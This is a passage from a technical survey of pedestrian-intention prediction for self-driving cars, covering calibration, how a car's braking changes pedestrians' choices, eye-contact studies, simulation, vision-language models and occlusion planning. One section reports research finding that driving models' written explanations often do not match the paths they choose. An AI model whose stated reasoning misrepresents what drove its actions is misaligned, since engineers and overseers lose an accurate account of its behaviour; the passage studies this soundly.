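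**Calibration.** A planner that weighs the risk of a collision against the cost of braking needs probabilities it can rely on. A model is well calibrated if, among all the cases where it is 80 percent confident, it is right about 80 percent of the time. Gesnouin and colleagues measured calibration by sorting predictions into groups with similar confidence and calculating the expected calibration error (ECE):

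*ECE = sum over groups of (share of predictions in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|*

Suppose a model assigns 90 percent confidence to its predictions for 100 people, and 75 are correct. For another 100 people, it assigns 60 percent confidence, and 60 are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, and each group contains half of the predictions, so the ECE is 0.075.

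Models that distinguish crossers from non-crossers equally well can differ greatly in calibration. In Gesnouin and colleagues' averaged predictions for JAAD-all, the video network C3D had an AUC of 0.70 and an ECE of 0.03, while SPI-Net, which uses skeletons, had an AUC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.22. A planner could use C3D's probabilities nearly as they are, but SPI-Net's would often be misleading. Good calibration isn't enough, though. On PIE, a model that gave every pedestrian a 28 percent chance of crossing would be almost perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding when to brake.

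**Effect on driving.** Some mistakes matter much more than others. A wrong forecast that someone will cross well behind the car need not affect the car's plan. Rasouli and Kotseruba partly measured this difference by having models predict which vertical strip of the camera image a pedestrian would occupy three seconds later. The best accuracy on PIE was 80 percent, but only 65 percent when they gave more weight to pedestrians who ended up near the centre of the image, in front of the car.

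A more direct test would be to run the same planner in simulation with and without the intention model, and compare collisions, hard braking, needless slowing and journey times. Recorded pedestrians can't respond when the simulated car slows earlier than the original driver did, so replaying them isn't enough. The woman outside the pharmacy would still wait at the kerb even if the simulated car stopped to let her cross.

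## How the car's own behaviour changes what people do

The woman outside the pharmacy waits because the car keeps coming. If it slows down, she may take that as an invitation and cross first. A self-driving car therefore changes the behaviour it is trying to predict. Its software forecasts what she will do and uses the forecast to choose a speed. She sees the car brake or carry on, and decides again. If the braking changes her mind, the earlier forecast is out of date.

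### Forecasts that depend on the car's plan

A plain forecast, *P(their path)*, averages over everything the car might do. A conditional forecast, *P(their path | our path)*, gives a separate probability for each plan the car is considering. The two are related as follows:

*P(crosses) = P(crosses | car yields) × P(car yields) + P(crosses | car continues) × P(car continues)*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people who want to cross at this spot go first 80 percent of the time when a car yields and 10 percent when it continues. In the training recordings, human drivers yielded to 20 percent of these people. The plain forecast is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 24 percent.

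| | She crosses first | She waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain forecast | 24% | 76% |
| If the car yields | 80% | 20% |
| If the car continues | 10% | 90% |

A forecast that ignores the car's next action may predict that a pedestrian will probably wait, even though she will probably cross if the car yields. A planner that uses only this forecast will treat yielding as a waste of time, since she seems likely to stay put anyway. The car then continues and she waits, which makes the forecast appear correct.

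A planner that uses conditional forecasts and puts too much weight on journey time could learn to rely on people keeping out of the car's way, because the pedestrian is more likely to wait if the car continues. A 10 percent chance that she steps out is far too high to rely on her waiting, so the planner also has to account for how bad each outcome would be.

Some recent models include the car's influence without going this far. The network in *Understanding Interaction as You Need* (Yu, Yu and Qiu, 2026) first estimates, without considering anyone else, where a pedestrian is heading. It then estimates how strongly the pedestrian and the car affect each other, on a scale from −1 (repulsion) to 1 (attraction), and revises the first estimate several times. But it takes the car's actual speed as input and outputs one probability of crossing, whereas a planner would need to enter two candidate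 plans and get a probability for each.

Recordings are also a poor guide to what those answers should be, because drivers choose whom to yield to. Suppose that half of the people at the kerb want to cross and the other half are waiting for a bus and never cross. Drivers yield to 20 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second, so 80 percent of the people they yield to want to cross. If 80 percent of those people then cross, the recordings show a crossing in 64 percent of the cases where a driver yielded. If a car yielded to everyone at the kerb, only 40 percent of them would cross.

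Statisticians write the second quantity as *P(their path | do(our path))*, where "do" means that somebody set the car's path regardless of who was standing there. A planner needs this quantity, but estimating it from recorded driving runs into the same problem as before, that the recorded car's speed reveals the driver's judgement. The error shrinks if the model receives the cues the driver used. If it can distinguish people waiting for a bus from people who want to cross, it can estimate the effect of yielding on each group separately.

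### Braking as a signal

For yielding to change what a pedestrian does, the pedestrian has to notice it. Deceleration alone doesn't show whether a car will stop in time, since that also depends on its speed and distance. One quantity that combines all three is the rate at which the time to arrival changes. If *d* is the car's distance, *v* its speed and *a* its deceleration, then:

*τ = d / v, and its rate of change is τ̇ = −1 + a × d / v²*

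At constant speed, *τ̇* is −1, because the time to arrival falls by one second every second. At −0.5, the car is braking just hard enough to stop at the pedestrian, and at anything higher it will stop before reaching them. For example, a car travelling at 40 km/h and braking at 1 metre per second squared has a *τ̇* of −0.35 when it is 80 metres away, so it will stop before reaching the pedestrian. At 40 metres away, the same speed and braking give a *τ̇* of −0.68, and the car will not stop in time unless it brakes harder. People can judge this without knowing the distance or speed, because they can estimate *τ* from how fast the car's image grows relative to the image's size.

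In the University of Leeds doctoral thesis *Cognitive Mechanisms of Behaviour Estimation*, Tzigieras (2025) tested how people judge approaching cars. Participants in a pedestrian simulator watched a car that held its speed, braked, or did some of each, and judged whether it was stopping. Their judgements depended on the car's deceleration, its speed, its time to arrival and what it had done earlier. A model that used only the visible evidence of braking matched the average judgements fairly well but did badly when the car kept a constant speed.

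Tzigieras then added to the model the assumption that people expect the driver to do whatever is most beneficial in the situation. The combined model matched the average judgements almost perfectly, including in a second experiment with new speeds and manoeuvres. It is less clear how well it would describe an individual pedestrian, or people facing real traffic.

Tzigieras suggests that pedestrians rely mainly on expectations while the car is far away and on its observed braking as it gets closer. If so, a self-driving car that starts to brake gently a long way off may get no response at first. The pedestrian keeps waiting, and software built to predict an immediate crossing might misclassify her as not wanting to cross and make the car speed up again. In *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions*, Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023)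 used the first of these experiments to study how such judgements affect the decision to cross.

In other experiments, people also acted on what they saw the car do. In *Hello, is it me you're stopping for* (Lee and colleagues, 2024), 30 people wearing headsets recognised from a car's deceleration that it was yielding, and they crossed more often when it yielded. Yang (2024) found that a vehicle's movement influenced crossing decisions more than a zebra crossing did.

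### The dispute over eye contact

Many people would say they look the driver in the eye before stepping out, and official road-safety advice often recommends it, but a driverless car can't return the look. People have long argued about whether that matters, partly because a look both lets the pedestrian see the car and shows the driver that the pedestrian has seen it.

Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2021), in *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, recorded 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich. At each place, one observer watched the pedestrian and another the driver. Nobody sounded a horn, and only two drivers flashed their lights. About 4 percent of drivers and 6 percent of pedestrians made a hand gesture, while 89 percent of pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle.

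We can learn little about eye contact from these figures. The researchers had planned to record it but dropped it after a trial run because they couldn't reliably tell when it happened. In a questionnaire straight after crossing, 27 percent of the pedestrians they asked said they had used eye contact to signal that they meant to cross. The figures also come from roads with speed limits of about 50 km/h, and Lee and colleagues expect more explicit signals at lower speeds and in deadlocks.

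AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019), in *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, tested whether pedestrians could see a driver's eyes. They photographed a car from 5 to 30 metres away in nine lighting conditions, including glare, shade and night. In one online experiment, about 180 people judged whether there was a driver in the car. In another, a similar number judged whether the driver was looking ahead or at the camera.

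At 15 metres, 91 percent of the answers about gaze were "I can't see", and even at 5 metres, 60 percent were. When people did judge it, they were right only about 60 percent of the time, not much better than chance. The share who believed that pedestrians can make eye contact through a windscreen fell from 79 percent before the experiment to 53 percent afterwards.

AlAdawy and colleagues also conclude that at 25 mph more than 99 percent of pedestrians would start to cross before they could see the driver. They did not watch anyone cross, but combined the photograph results with earlier research on the gaps in traffic that people accept. Their argument is convincing for someone who walks out ahead of a moving car, since a car at that speed covers 30 metres in 2.7 seconds. It is weaker for someone who waits until the car has almost stopped, because the windscreen may then be only a few metres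 away. The photographs, shown on ordinary computer screens, probably also had less detail than a person at the kerb would see.

Eye-tracking gives some support to AlAdawy and colleagues. In *Pedestrian gaze pattern before crossing road in a naturalistic traffic setting*, Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) found that people deciding whether to cross looked at the car's nearer headlight, and then at its front and near side as it approached. Those parts show the car's position and speed, but not what the driver is looking at.

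The best evidence on the other side concerns drivers. In 2015 Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier sent four students to pedestrian crossings in France. The students either stared at each approaching driver's face or looked just above the driver's head, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings*. *Conditions that influence drivers' …* reports that, in a sample of 2,560 drivers, 67.7 percent of those who were stared at stopped, compared with 55.1 percent of the others. With this many drivers, a difference of nearly 13 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the students knew what the experiment was about, and they may have stood differently when they stared.

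Ren, Jiang and Wang (2016), in *Analysis of the Influence of Pedestrians' eye Contact on Drivers' Comfort Boundary*, ran a similar test on 3,000 drivers in Beijing, with a student who stood beside a 40 km/h road and never crossed. They timed each car between marks five metres apart. The paper reports that drivers began to slow nearly five metres earlier when the student tried to make eye contact, though the difference calculated from its published counts is about four metres. The median time to collision when drivers began to slow rose from 3.24 to 3.48 seconds. Only ten cars stopped, three of them in the eye-contact group, so trying to make eye contact made drivers slightly more cautious but rarely got them to give way.

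In an older study, also described in *Conditions that influence drivers'*, vehicles instead went more slowly when the pedestrian did *not* look at them, although the difference was statistically significant at only one of two sites. The pedestrian in that study was walking and looking straight ahead. This may explain the conflict, since drivers can choose whether to yield to someone who waits and looks at them, but have to brake for someone who walks out without looking.

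A driver's gaze also has some effect on pedestrians. In *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety* (2022), people watched videos of an approaching car and held down a key whenever they felt safe to cross. They held it down more when the driver made eye contact. *From sight to insight*, a thesis that includes this experiment, reports that the car's motion had the dominant effect. Theisen and colleagues also cite Pipkorn and colleagues' 2024 analysis of real encounters, in which gaze in both directions played a part in pedestrians' decisions.

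Most of these results are compatible, because a driver can see a pedestrian through the windscreen much better than the pedestrian can see the driver. The pedestrian's face is in daylight, while reflections and the dark interior obscure the driver's. A pedestrian's look can therefore influence a driver even if the pedestrian never sees the driver's eyes.

The findings of Lee, AlAdawy and their colleagues matter most for the design of driverless cars. They suggest that pedestrians mainly need to see the car slow down, and can usually do without seeing a driver's face. AlAdawy and colleagues describe an experiment in which most pedestrians crossed in front of a car that seemed to have no driver. In another, though, many people said they would not cross, because nothing confirmed that the car had noticed them. It is also hard to replace the driver's face with lights and sounds. Lee and colleagues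 cite an experiment in which people rated the same pulsing light and fast sound as the best signal for both "I am giving way" and "I will start moving".

The French and Chinese experiments show that drivers treat a pedestrian's look as a request. The students were following a script, so their looks contained no information about whether they wanted to cross. The drivers' response affects the recordings used for training. Suppose one group of pedestrians stares at drivers and another doesn't, but both are equally eager to cross, and both go first 80 percent of the time when a car yields and 10 percent when it doesn't. If drivers yield to them at the French rates, 57 percent of those who stare will cross first, compared with 49 percent of those who don't. A model would learn that staring predicts crossing, but the whole difference comes from the drivers and would disappear around a self-driving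 car that ignored stares.

### Habits that differ between places

A cue that is useful in one city may not be useful in another, because its value depends partly on how local drivers respond, and pedestrians' habits vary too. Lee and colleagues' figures for one junction in each city they studied, all without a zebra crossing, give some idea of which cues might transfer.

| | Leeds | Athens | Munich |
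| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pedestrian looked towards the vehicle | 88% | 86% | 88% |
| Pedestrian made a hand gesture | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Pedestrian slowed or stopped | 85% | 56% | 78% |
| Pedestrian crossed without stopping | 39% | 38% | 3% |
| Driver slowed for the pedestrian | 30% | 17% | 21% |

Looking was equally common in all three cities, but slowing down was not an equally reliable sign of stopping. The counts imply that more than a quarter of the people who slowed in Leeds never came to a stop, compared with at most 4 percent in Munich. A model trained at the Munich junction would predict with near certainty that a person who slowed was going to stop, and in Leeds it would often be wrong.

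These habits may not be national. The Leeds junction was at a university, where 83 percent of the pedestrians looked like young adults, compared with 24 percent in Athens. Whether the cause is the country, the street or the students, a car has to relearn the cue.

Direct comparisons between countries are often weak. In *Research on Communication Analysis between Vehicles and Pedestrians at Unsignalized Crosswalks*, Bamba and Misaki (2024) asked only 21 Japanese people and 10 Americans what they would do if they wanted to cross and a car was near. Among the Japanese respondents, 90.5 percent chose eye contact, compared with 40 percent of the Americans, most of whom preferred a hand gesture. Bamba and Misaki also analysed the movements of five pedestrians from each country, and all five Americans raised a hand. But the American clips came from YouTube videos of police "crosswalk stings" in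 Los Angeles, so some of those pedestrians may have been decoys trying to be noticed.

Even a modest real difference would matter. Suppose that in each of two cities, 40 percent of the people who don't cross look at the car. Among those who do cross, 90 percent look in the first city and 50 percent in the second. A missing look would then have a likelihood ratio for crossing of 0.17 in the first city, which is good evidence that someone will stay put, and 0.83 in the second, which is almost no evidence.

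### Simulated pedestrians that react

Simulation seems to offer a way round the shortage of suitable recordings. An engineer can place the same pedestrian at the same kerb a thousand times and have the car yield in half the runs, which removes the bias that arises when drivers choose whom to yield to. People in replayed recordings can't react to the simulated car, so Waymo relies on closed-loop simulation, in which other road users respond to what the car does.

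If developers trained the simulated pedestrians on ordinary recordings, the pedestrians' responses to the car will have the same bias as the recordings. They may step out in front of a yielding car 64 percent of the time when the true figure is 40 percent. Running more simulations would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

Simulating gaze and posture is a further problem. Waymo's account of its simulator covers how traffic moves, but not where simulated pedestrians look or how they stand. A simulator that represents people only as moving boxes leaves these cues out, and drawing realistic bodies over the boxes would not be enough. If the software picks a pedestrian's path first and then adds a generic walking animation, the head movements are unrelated to the choice of path, and a model trained on them would learn to ignore head movements. If a programmer makes every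 pedestrian glance at the car one second before crossing, the model will learn that rule.

A realistic simulated pedestrian would need head movements that depend on both the crossing decision and the car. In a 2024 laboratory experiment by Yang and colleagues, described by Theisen and colleagues, an automated car gave way in three quarters of the trials. From six seconds to one second before they set off, participants turned their heads at a steady rate of about 20 degrees per second, probably because they were monitoring the car. The rate then rose to about 70 degrees per second as they began to cross. Developers could use measurements like these to build and check simulated pedestrians, but so far the measurements cover a narrow range of situations. In this experiment, everyone started from a standstill and the cars came only from the right.

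## Vision-language models as a source of context

Researchers have measured pedestrians' head movements in only a few situations, and a test fleet seldom records the rarest street scenes. But people have photographed and written about nearly all of these situations. Much of a vision-language model's (VLM's) training data comes from the web, so it probably includes descriptions of officers directing traffic, parents dropping children at school and lanes closed for roadworks. The model may have learned that people at a bus stop look up the road for the bus, even if no driving dataset labels this. A car could then give less weight to a glance towards traffic at a bus stop, without a developer writing a rule for it.

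Waymo gives the example of a burning vehicle. If the lane beside it is clear, software that only checks for free space would drive past. A VLM can recognise the fire and prompt the car to turn round or take another route. Forecasting what a pedestrian will do in the next few seconds is harder because it also depends on small, brief movements.

### From camera frames to a forecast

A VLM's image encoder divides each picture into patches and converts them into embeddings. A language model processes these embeddings together with the words of a question and calculates a probability for every possible next word.

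Vinkestijn and You use these probabilities to predict crossings. Their software takes eight frames from about half a second of video, arranges them in a single image and draws a red box around the pedestrian. The prompt asks whether this person will cross in two to four seconds. It lists seven cues to check, including head direction, waiting at the kerb, the traffic light and the car's recent speed, which it gives in a sentence. The model has to answer "yes" or "no", and the software uses the probabilities of those two words:

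*q = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))*

If "yes" has a probability of 0.45 and "no" has 0.30, *q* is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 0.6. The software then takes a weighted average of *q* and the probability from a second model, such as one that uses only the pedestrian's bounding box and the car's speed. A planner could use the result like any other crossing forecast.

A VLM can also write an explanation, which some driving models use as an input when they choose a path, or pass its embeddings directly to the planner. Greer, Keskar and colleagues (2026), in *Vision and Language*, report that giving a planner an embedding of the whole scene did not make its paths more accurate. They argue that such an embedding describes the scene in general terms, while planning depends on where things are. However, the planner made fewer rare but severe errors when it received passenger-style instructions that referred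 to something in view.

### What a more detailed prompt adds

The simplest way to use a VLM is to ask it questions without any further training. Azarmi and colleagues tested how much the wording of those questions matters, using OpenAI's GPT-4V and 365 clips from JAAD, PIE and Frontal Urban-PIP. Each clip had 16 frames, and the model had to predict what the pedestrian would do over the next 16 frames, about half a second. They wrote 13 versions of each kind of prompt, then had ChatGPT rephrase the best ones over 40 rounds. The table gives the accuracy of the best prompt of each kind.

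| Prompt | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The model's role and the question | 0.54 |
| Plus an instruction to observe posture, limbs and body orientation | 0.62 |
| Plus posture and the car's speed as a number | 0.64 |
| Plus posture and the car's motion in words | 0.70 |
| Plus posture and the change in speed over a stated time | 0.72 |

Asking about posture added 8 points, and describing how the car's speed had changed added another 10. The 2-point gain from giving only the speed itself could be due to chance in a sample of this size. All the scores are probably a little high, because the researchers seem to have measured them on the same clips they used to select the prompts.

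The gain from including speed in the prompt is weak evidence of how well the model interprets pedestrians, because a prompt that mentions braking may also reveal the human driver's judgement.

On separate test clips, GPT-4V had an accuracy of 0.74 on JAAD, 0.81 on PIE and 0.74 on Frontal Urban-PIP, compared with 0.70, 0.91 and 0.73 for the best conventional models. PIP-Net was ten percentage points more accurate than GPT-4V on PIE, by far the largest of the three test sets, although Azarmi and colleagues conclude that VLMs perform better. The other VLMs they tested, GPT-4 mini and two sizes of LLaVA-Next, did worse than GPT-4V on all three datasets.

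### Newer models and motion

These models are now old. In the night-time comparison described earlier, the 2026 model ChatGPT 5.5 did better than always answering "no", but clearly worse than five licensed drivers. *Can MLLMs Reason over Surround-View Driving Videos?* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on a wider range of driving skills, using 4,303 questions about videos from six cameras around a car. The table gives scores out of 100.

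| | People | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting intentions | 77.7 | 85.1 | 83.4 | 76.6 |
| Describing how objects moved | 80.3 | 65.4 | 52.9 | 63.8 |
| Tracking objects | 90.1 | 61.2 | 64.3 | 57.3 |
| Planning the car's next action | 95.9 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 86.5 |
| All questions | 88.5 | 80.1 | 78.3 | 75.9 |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than people at predicting intentions, but this is weak evidence that they can infer pedestrians' intentions. The questions were not specifically about pedestrians, and an AI model wrote both the questions and the reference answers. People only removed the faulty ones, so the answers may favour the way such models describe a scene. The much older GPT-4o scored 85.3 on intentions, as high as GPT-5.5, but only 46.3 on how objects moved, so a model can apparently answer many of the intention questions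 without closely tracking movement.

Motion was also the main weakness in *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz, 2026). They showed more than 25 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, short sequences of frames from a moving car and asked about the car's motion, the road and traffic lights. The best model answered 57 percent correctly, compared with 54 to 65 percent for eight people. Most models recognised traffic lights well, but none had an F1 score above 0.25 for judging whether the car was speeding up or slowing down. People scored only 0.27 to 0.40 on the same task.

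Accuracy also depended on the input. Using three or four frames instead of one raised it by nearly a third, but more frames brought no further gain. Accuracy was 0.59 with frames one second apart and 0.51 with frames 0.2 seconds apart, probably because closely spaced frames look almost the same. A resolution of 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels) gave 95 percent of the best performance.

These settings work better for traffic lights than for pedestrians. Crossing tests usually supply only half a second of video, and the frames are nearly identical, but a model that processed one frame per second could miss a quick turn of the head. With the camera from the earlier example, a head 20 metres away is 29 pixels wide, and shrinking the image to a width of 1,280 pixels would reduce the head to about ten.

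### Fine-tuning for crossing prediction

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on labelled examples of one task. A common method, LoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them:

*W = W₀ + BA*

*W₀* is one of the model's weight matrices, and *B* and *A* are narrow matrices whose product has the same dimensions. If *W₀* is 4,000 by 4,000, it contains 16 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, training adjusts only the 64,000 numbers in *B* and *A*. This reduces computation and helps preserve what the model learned from the web.

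*Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (Li, Su et al., 2026) measured how much fine-tuning helps. The study used 6,047 samples from a virtual-reality experiment in which people walked near automated shuttles. Each model received two seconds of video from the pedestrian's own viewpoint and predicted whether that person would cross or yield in the next second. The people in the test data did not appear in the training data.

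| Model | Accuracy | Time per sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always "yield" | 0.567 | – |
| Six VLMs without fine-tuning | 0.567 to 0.632 | 0.01 to 1.35 s |
| The best of these, reasoning step by step | 0.568 to 0.594 | 2.3 to 3.8 s |
| Specialised baseline | 0.727 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, fine-tuned | 0.777 | 0.12 s |
| GroundVQA, fine-tuned | 0.789 | 0.007 s |

Without fine-tuning, no VLM came close to the specialised baseline, a small network trained on features from a pretrained image model. After fine-tuning, two VLMs beat it by 5 to 6 points, and both were quick.

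Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the best untrained model slower and less accurate. Li and colleagues suggest that writing out its reasoning led the model to rely more on language and less on the images. In one example, the model correctly identified the shuttle and the pedestrian's destination but wrote that the shuttle was moving, when the shuttle had stopped to let the person cross. Azarmi and colleagues had found that prompts that split the task into steps worked best, so the effect may depend on the model and the wording of the prompt.

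Adding gaze data improved accuracy further. When the fine-tuned Qwen model also received the pedestrian's position, speed and point of gaze on the screen, its accuracy was about 0.83, which was 14.5 percent higher than the baseline's. But a headset measured that gaze, which a car cannot do from across the street, and a car doesn't have the pedestrian's view of the scene either. The study is therefore better evidence that VLMs can learn to predict crossings than of how accurately a car could do so.

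Vinkestijn and You tested a fine-tuned VLM on video from a real car. The table compares the VLM's results on PIE with those of TrEP, an earlier model that uses only the pedestrian's bounding box and the car's speed.

| | AUC, 3 s ahead | AUC, 4 s ahead | F1, 3 s ahead | F1, 4 s ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrEP | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned VLM | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
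| Both combined | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The VLM did worse than TrEP, even though it had the images. Combining the two gave the best results, so the VLM must have captured some information that the boxes and speed did not provide.

This information probably did not come from the pedestrian's head. The researchers removed one cue at a time from the prompt and fine-tuned the model again each time. Removing the question about head direction and gaze slightly raised the AUC for predictions four seconds ahead, to 0.79, while removing the sentence about the car's speed lowered it to 0.70. However, heads may have been too small for the model to make out, because the software shrank each frame to 336 by 336 pixels. At that width, the head that was 29 pixels wide in the earlier example would cover fewer than three. A closer crop of the pedestrian would be a fairer test of the head and gaze cue.

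The VLM's apparent advantage on JAAD is also uncertain. The test of predictions four seconds ahead used only 59 clips, about 20 of which showed a crossing. By a rough calculation, the VLM's AUC of 0.63 has a margin of error of 0.15 either way, so its predictions could have been no better than chance.

### The time an answer takes

A forecast also has to arrive in time to be useful. *S1Arena-MM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) timed 33 openly available models on an Nvidia H100, a powerful data-centre chip. Given a short video, the models took a median of 0.3 to 1.4 seconds to produce probabilities without writing any text. Qwen3.8-27B, one of the newer models, took 0.68 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 9 metres. The longer of Li and colleagues' step-by-step prompts took 3.8 seconds (53 metres), as long as the average warning from head movements in the 2014 pavement experiment.

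Longer reasoning raised accuracy on video for 12 of the 13 models that Lin and colleagues tested with it. It also worsened the Brier score, which penalises probabilities far from what happened, for 12 of the 13. Regardless of the amount of reasoning, no model exceeded 61 percent accuracy when predicting whether objects would touch or collide, where guessing scores 50 percent.

The probabilities can also depend heavily on how developers trained the model. In one example from JAAD, Qwen3.8-27B gave a 27 percent probability that a pedestrian would start to cross within two seconds. A version of that model trained further to make decisions, called d3, gave 85 percent. A difference that large could determine whether a car brakes for the pedestrian.

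### Waymo's fast and slow networks

Waymo has built its system around these limits. In August 2026, the company wrote that VLMs are good at high-level reasoning, but that a VLM alone can't control a car in real time because it takes too long to respond and doesn't judge well enough where things are. It had earlier built EMMA, a research model based on Google's Gemini that turned camera images directly into a path for the car. According to Understanding AI, Waymo's researchers found that EMMA had poor spatial reasoning and needed a lot of computing power. Dolgov, the company's co-chief executive, said a single model of this kind makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale.

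Waymo's current design therefore runs the sensor fusion encoder described earlier alongside a VLM. The encoder locates objects quickly, while the VLM interprets the camera images more slowly. Waymo trained the VLM using Gemini and then fine-tuned it on its own driving data. A third network, the world decoder, uses both outputs to make forecasts and plan the car's path. If something appears from behind a parked car, the system can react using the fast encoder alone.

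This arrangement suits context that lasts. Roadworks, a bus stop or an officer at a junction will usually still be there a second later, so a slightly old answer is still useful, whereas a glance may already be over. In the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, a slow network could estimate how likely people in this place are to cross and how informative a glance is there, while a fast one detects the glance. Waymo has not said that its system divides the work this way.

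The full-size models are too large to run in a car, so Waymo uses *distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher". A student can learn more from a teacher than from recordings alone. If a person waited at the kerb, the recording shows only that outcome, but the teacher might assign a probability of 70 percent to waiting and 30 percent to crossing, which indicates how uncertain the situation was. The teacher can also provide such probabilities for unlabelled recordings.

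A student model may still lose some of the broad knowledge that made the VLM attractive. If its training includes few scenes with an officer at a dark junction, it has little chance to learn how the teacher would respond. Waymo says that distillation retains the teachers' superior performance, but its description of the system gives no figures to support this and does not show how much the VLM improves forecasts for pedestrians.

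### Models that explain their driving

Other developers have published models that generate a written reason before choosing a path. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 generate one sentence, for example that the car will slow for a pedestrian, and a second network then generates the path. Alpamayo 1.5 has the same design as Alpamayo-R1 but received additional training by reinforcement learning. AutoVLA generates a longer chain of reasoning and then the path, both token by token. ORION answers a series of questions about the scene and passes an embedding to its planner.

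Such explanations would be valuable if they showed why the car acted as it did. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this by changing the text while leaving the images alone. They replaced the stated decision in one test, for example changing "nudge left" to "nudge right", and deleted the text in another. They measured how far the path moved, subtracted the movement caused by a harmless rewording, and compared the result with the effect of blanking the cameras.

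| Model | Different decision | Text deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 19% | 0% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 15% | 7% |
| AutoVLA | 10% | 26% |
| ORION (on a different dataset) | 0% | 7% |

*Average change in the path, as a share of the change when the cameras were blanked.*

The content of the text influenced Alpamayo 1.5 more than it did the other models, but even there, changing the decision in the text moved the path only a fifth as much as blanking the cameras did. Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its content did.

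Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the models' unedited explanations matched their paths. When AutoVLA's explanation described a move to the left or right, its path ended on that side in about nine cases out of ten. For Alpamayo 1.5 the two matched in 71 of 155 cases, and for Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, which is no better than chance. The test may wrongly count some small manoeuvres as mismatches, because a car that moves slightly left on a road that bends right will still end up further to the right. But such bends would have to be common to explain agreement this low.

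The models' explanations responded to the images. When the researchers erased an object that a model had cited as its reason, the new explanation no longer mentioned it, but the new path did not always match the new explanation.

*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an even weaker link between the text and the path. When models were given contradictory reasons for the same scene, including emergency braking and aggressive acceleration, their paths barely changed as long as they had either the images or the car's recent motion. The paper reports no measurable influence of the text in Alpamayo 1.5, where Manalu and colleagues found some. The two studies used different edits and measures, which may explain the disagreement. Both found that the images matter far more than the text.

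A path that depends mainly on the images can still be safe, and may be safer than one that follows mistaken written reasoning. Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model reached its decision. A model may benefit from learning to write explanations even if they are inaccurate. Written reasoning is also too slow for real-time driving, so developers build faster models that skip some or all of it. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, warns that these models may keep the improvement in driving but lose the link between reasoning and action.

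Training can strengthen the link between a model's stated reasoning and its actions. Gammelli and Pavone report that their method improved faithfulness by 4 percent over the best existing way of aligning the two, and by 18 percent over training that only reduced errors in the path, while driving performance remained competitive. Until such methods work much better, an engineer would learn more about whether a car slowed for a pedestrian by erasing the pedestrian from the recorded images and rerunning the model than by reading the model's explanation.

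## Hidden pedestrians, school streets and the value of slowing early

A car sometimes has to slow down for a pedestrian its sensors cannot detect. Parked vans, hedges and queues of traffic hide people from both cameras and lidar, a problem called *occlusion*. The car then has no posture or gaze to measure and no track to extrapolate, so it has only indirect evidence: the time of day, the kind of street and the people in view.

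An object list helps little with hidden pedestrians because it contains only what the detector found. It is the same whether the gap between two parked cars is empty or hides a child.

### Planning for someone the sensors cannot see

The software first has to work out which parts of the street are hidden. A laser pulse that bounces off the side of an SUV shows that the space between the sensor and the SUV is empty, but not what is behind the SUV. An occupancy grid can therefore mark each cell as filled, empty or unknown.

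The planner can then place a hypothetical pedestrian at the edge of each unknown area, where someone could step into the car's path soonest. The car can keep moving, as long as the planner chooses a speed and a position in the lane that leave enough room to brake if the sensors detect a real person.

One approach is to plan for the worst case, in which someone is there and runs out at the worst possible moment. Let *g* be the sideways distance from the parked vehicles to the car's path, *u* the person's speed, *t* the car's reaction delay and *a* its deceleration. The person reaches the car's path *g/u* seconds after coming into view. The highest safe speed is then:

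*v = 2a × (g/u − t)*

At this speed, the car can stop before hitting anyone who is far enough ahead to reach its path before it passes. The table uses the same 0.3-second delay and hard braking (6 m/s²) as the earlier braking example.

| Distance from parked vehicles to the car's path | Highest safe speed, person walking (1.5 m/s) | Highest safe speed, person running (3 m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
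| 1.5 m | 30 km/h (19 mph) | 9 km/h (5 mph) |
| 2 m | 45 km/h (28 mph) | 16 km/h (10 mph) |
| 3 m | 73 km/h (46 mph) | 30 km/h (19 mph) |

A car's distance from parked cars matters as much as its speed. Where the lane is wide enough, moving half a metre further out nearly doubles the safe speed if a child runs out, without adding time to the trip. But a car that always planned for a running child would have to drive very slowly past most of the parked cars in a city, day and night.

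The alternative is to estimate how likely it is that someone will run out. Suppose the car passes 1.5 metres from a queue of stopped vehicles and a child runs out at 3 metres per second. The car hits the child only if the child comes into view during a short period, when the car is too close to stop but has not yet gone past. The length of this period is roughly:

*t + v / (2a) − g/u*

It is 0.43 seconds at 17 mph and 0.17 seconds at 10 mph. These figures exclude children who get across in time or run into the side of the car. If the queue is 30 metres long, slowing from 17 to 10 mph adds 2.8 seconds to the journey. The rates in the first row of the next table are invented.

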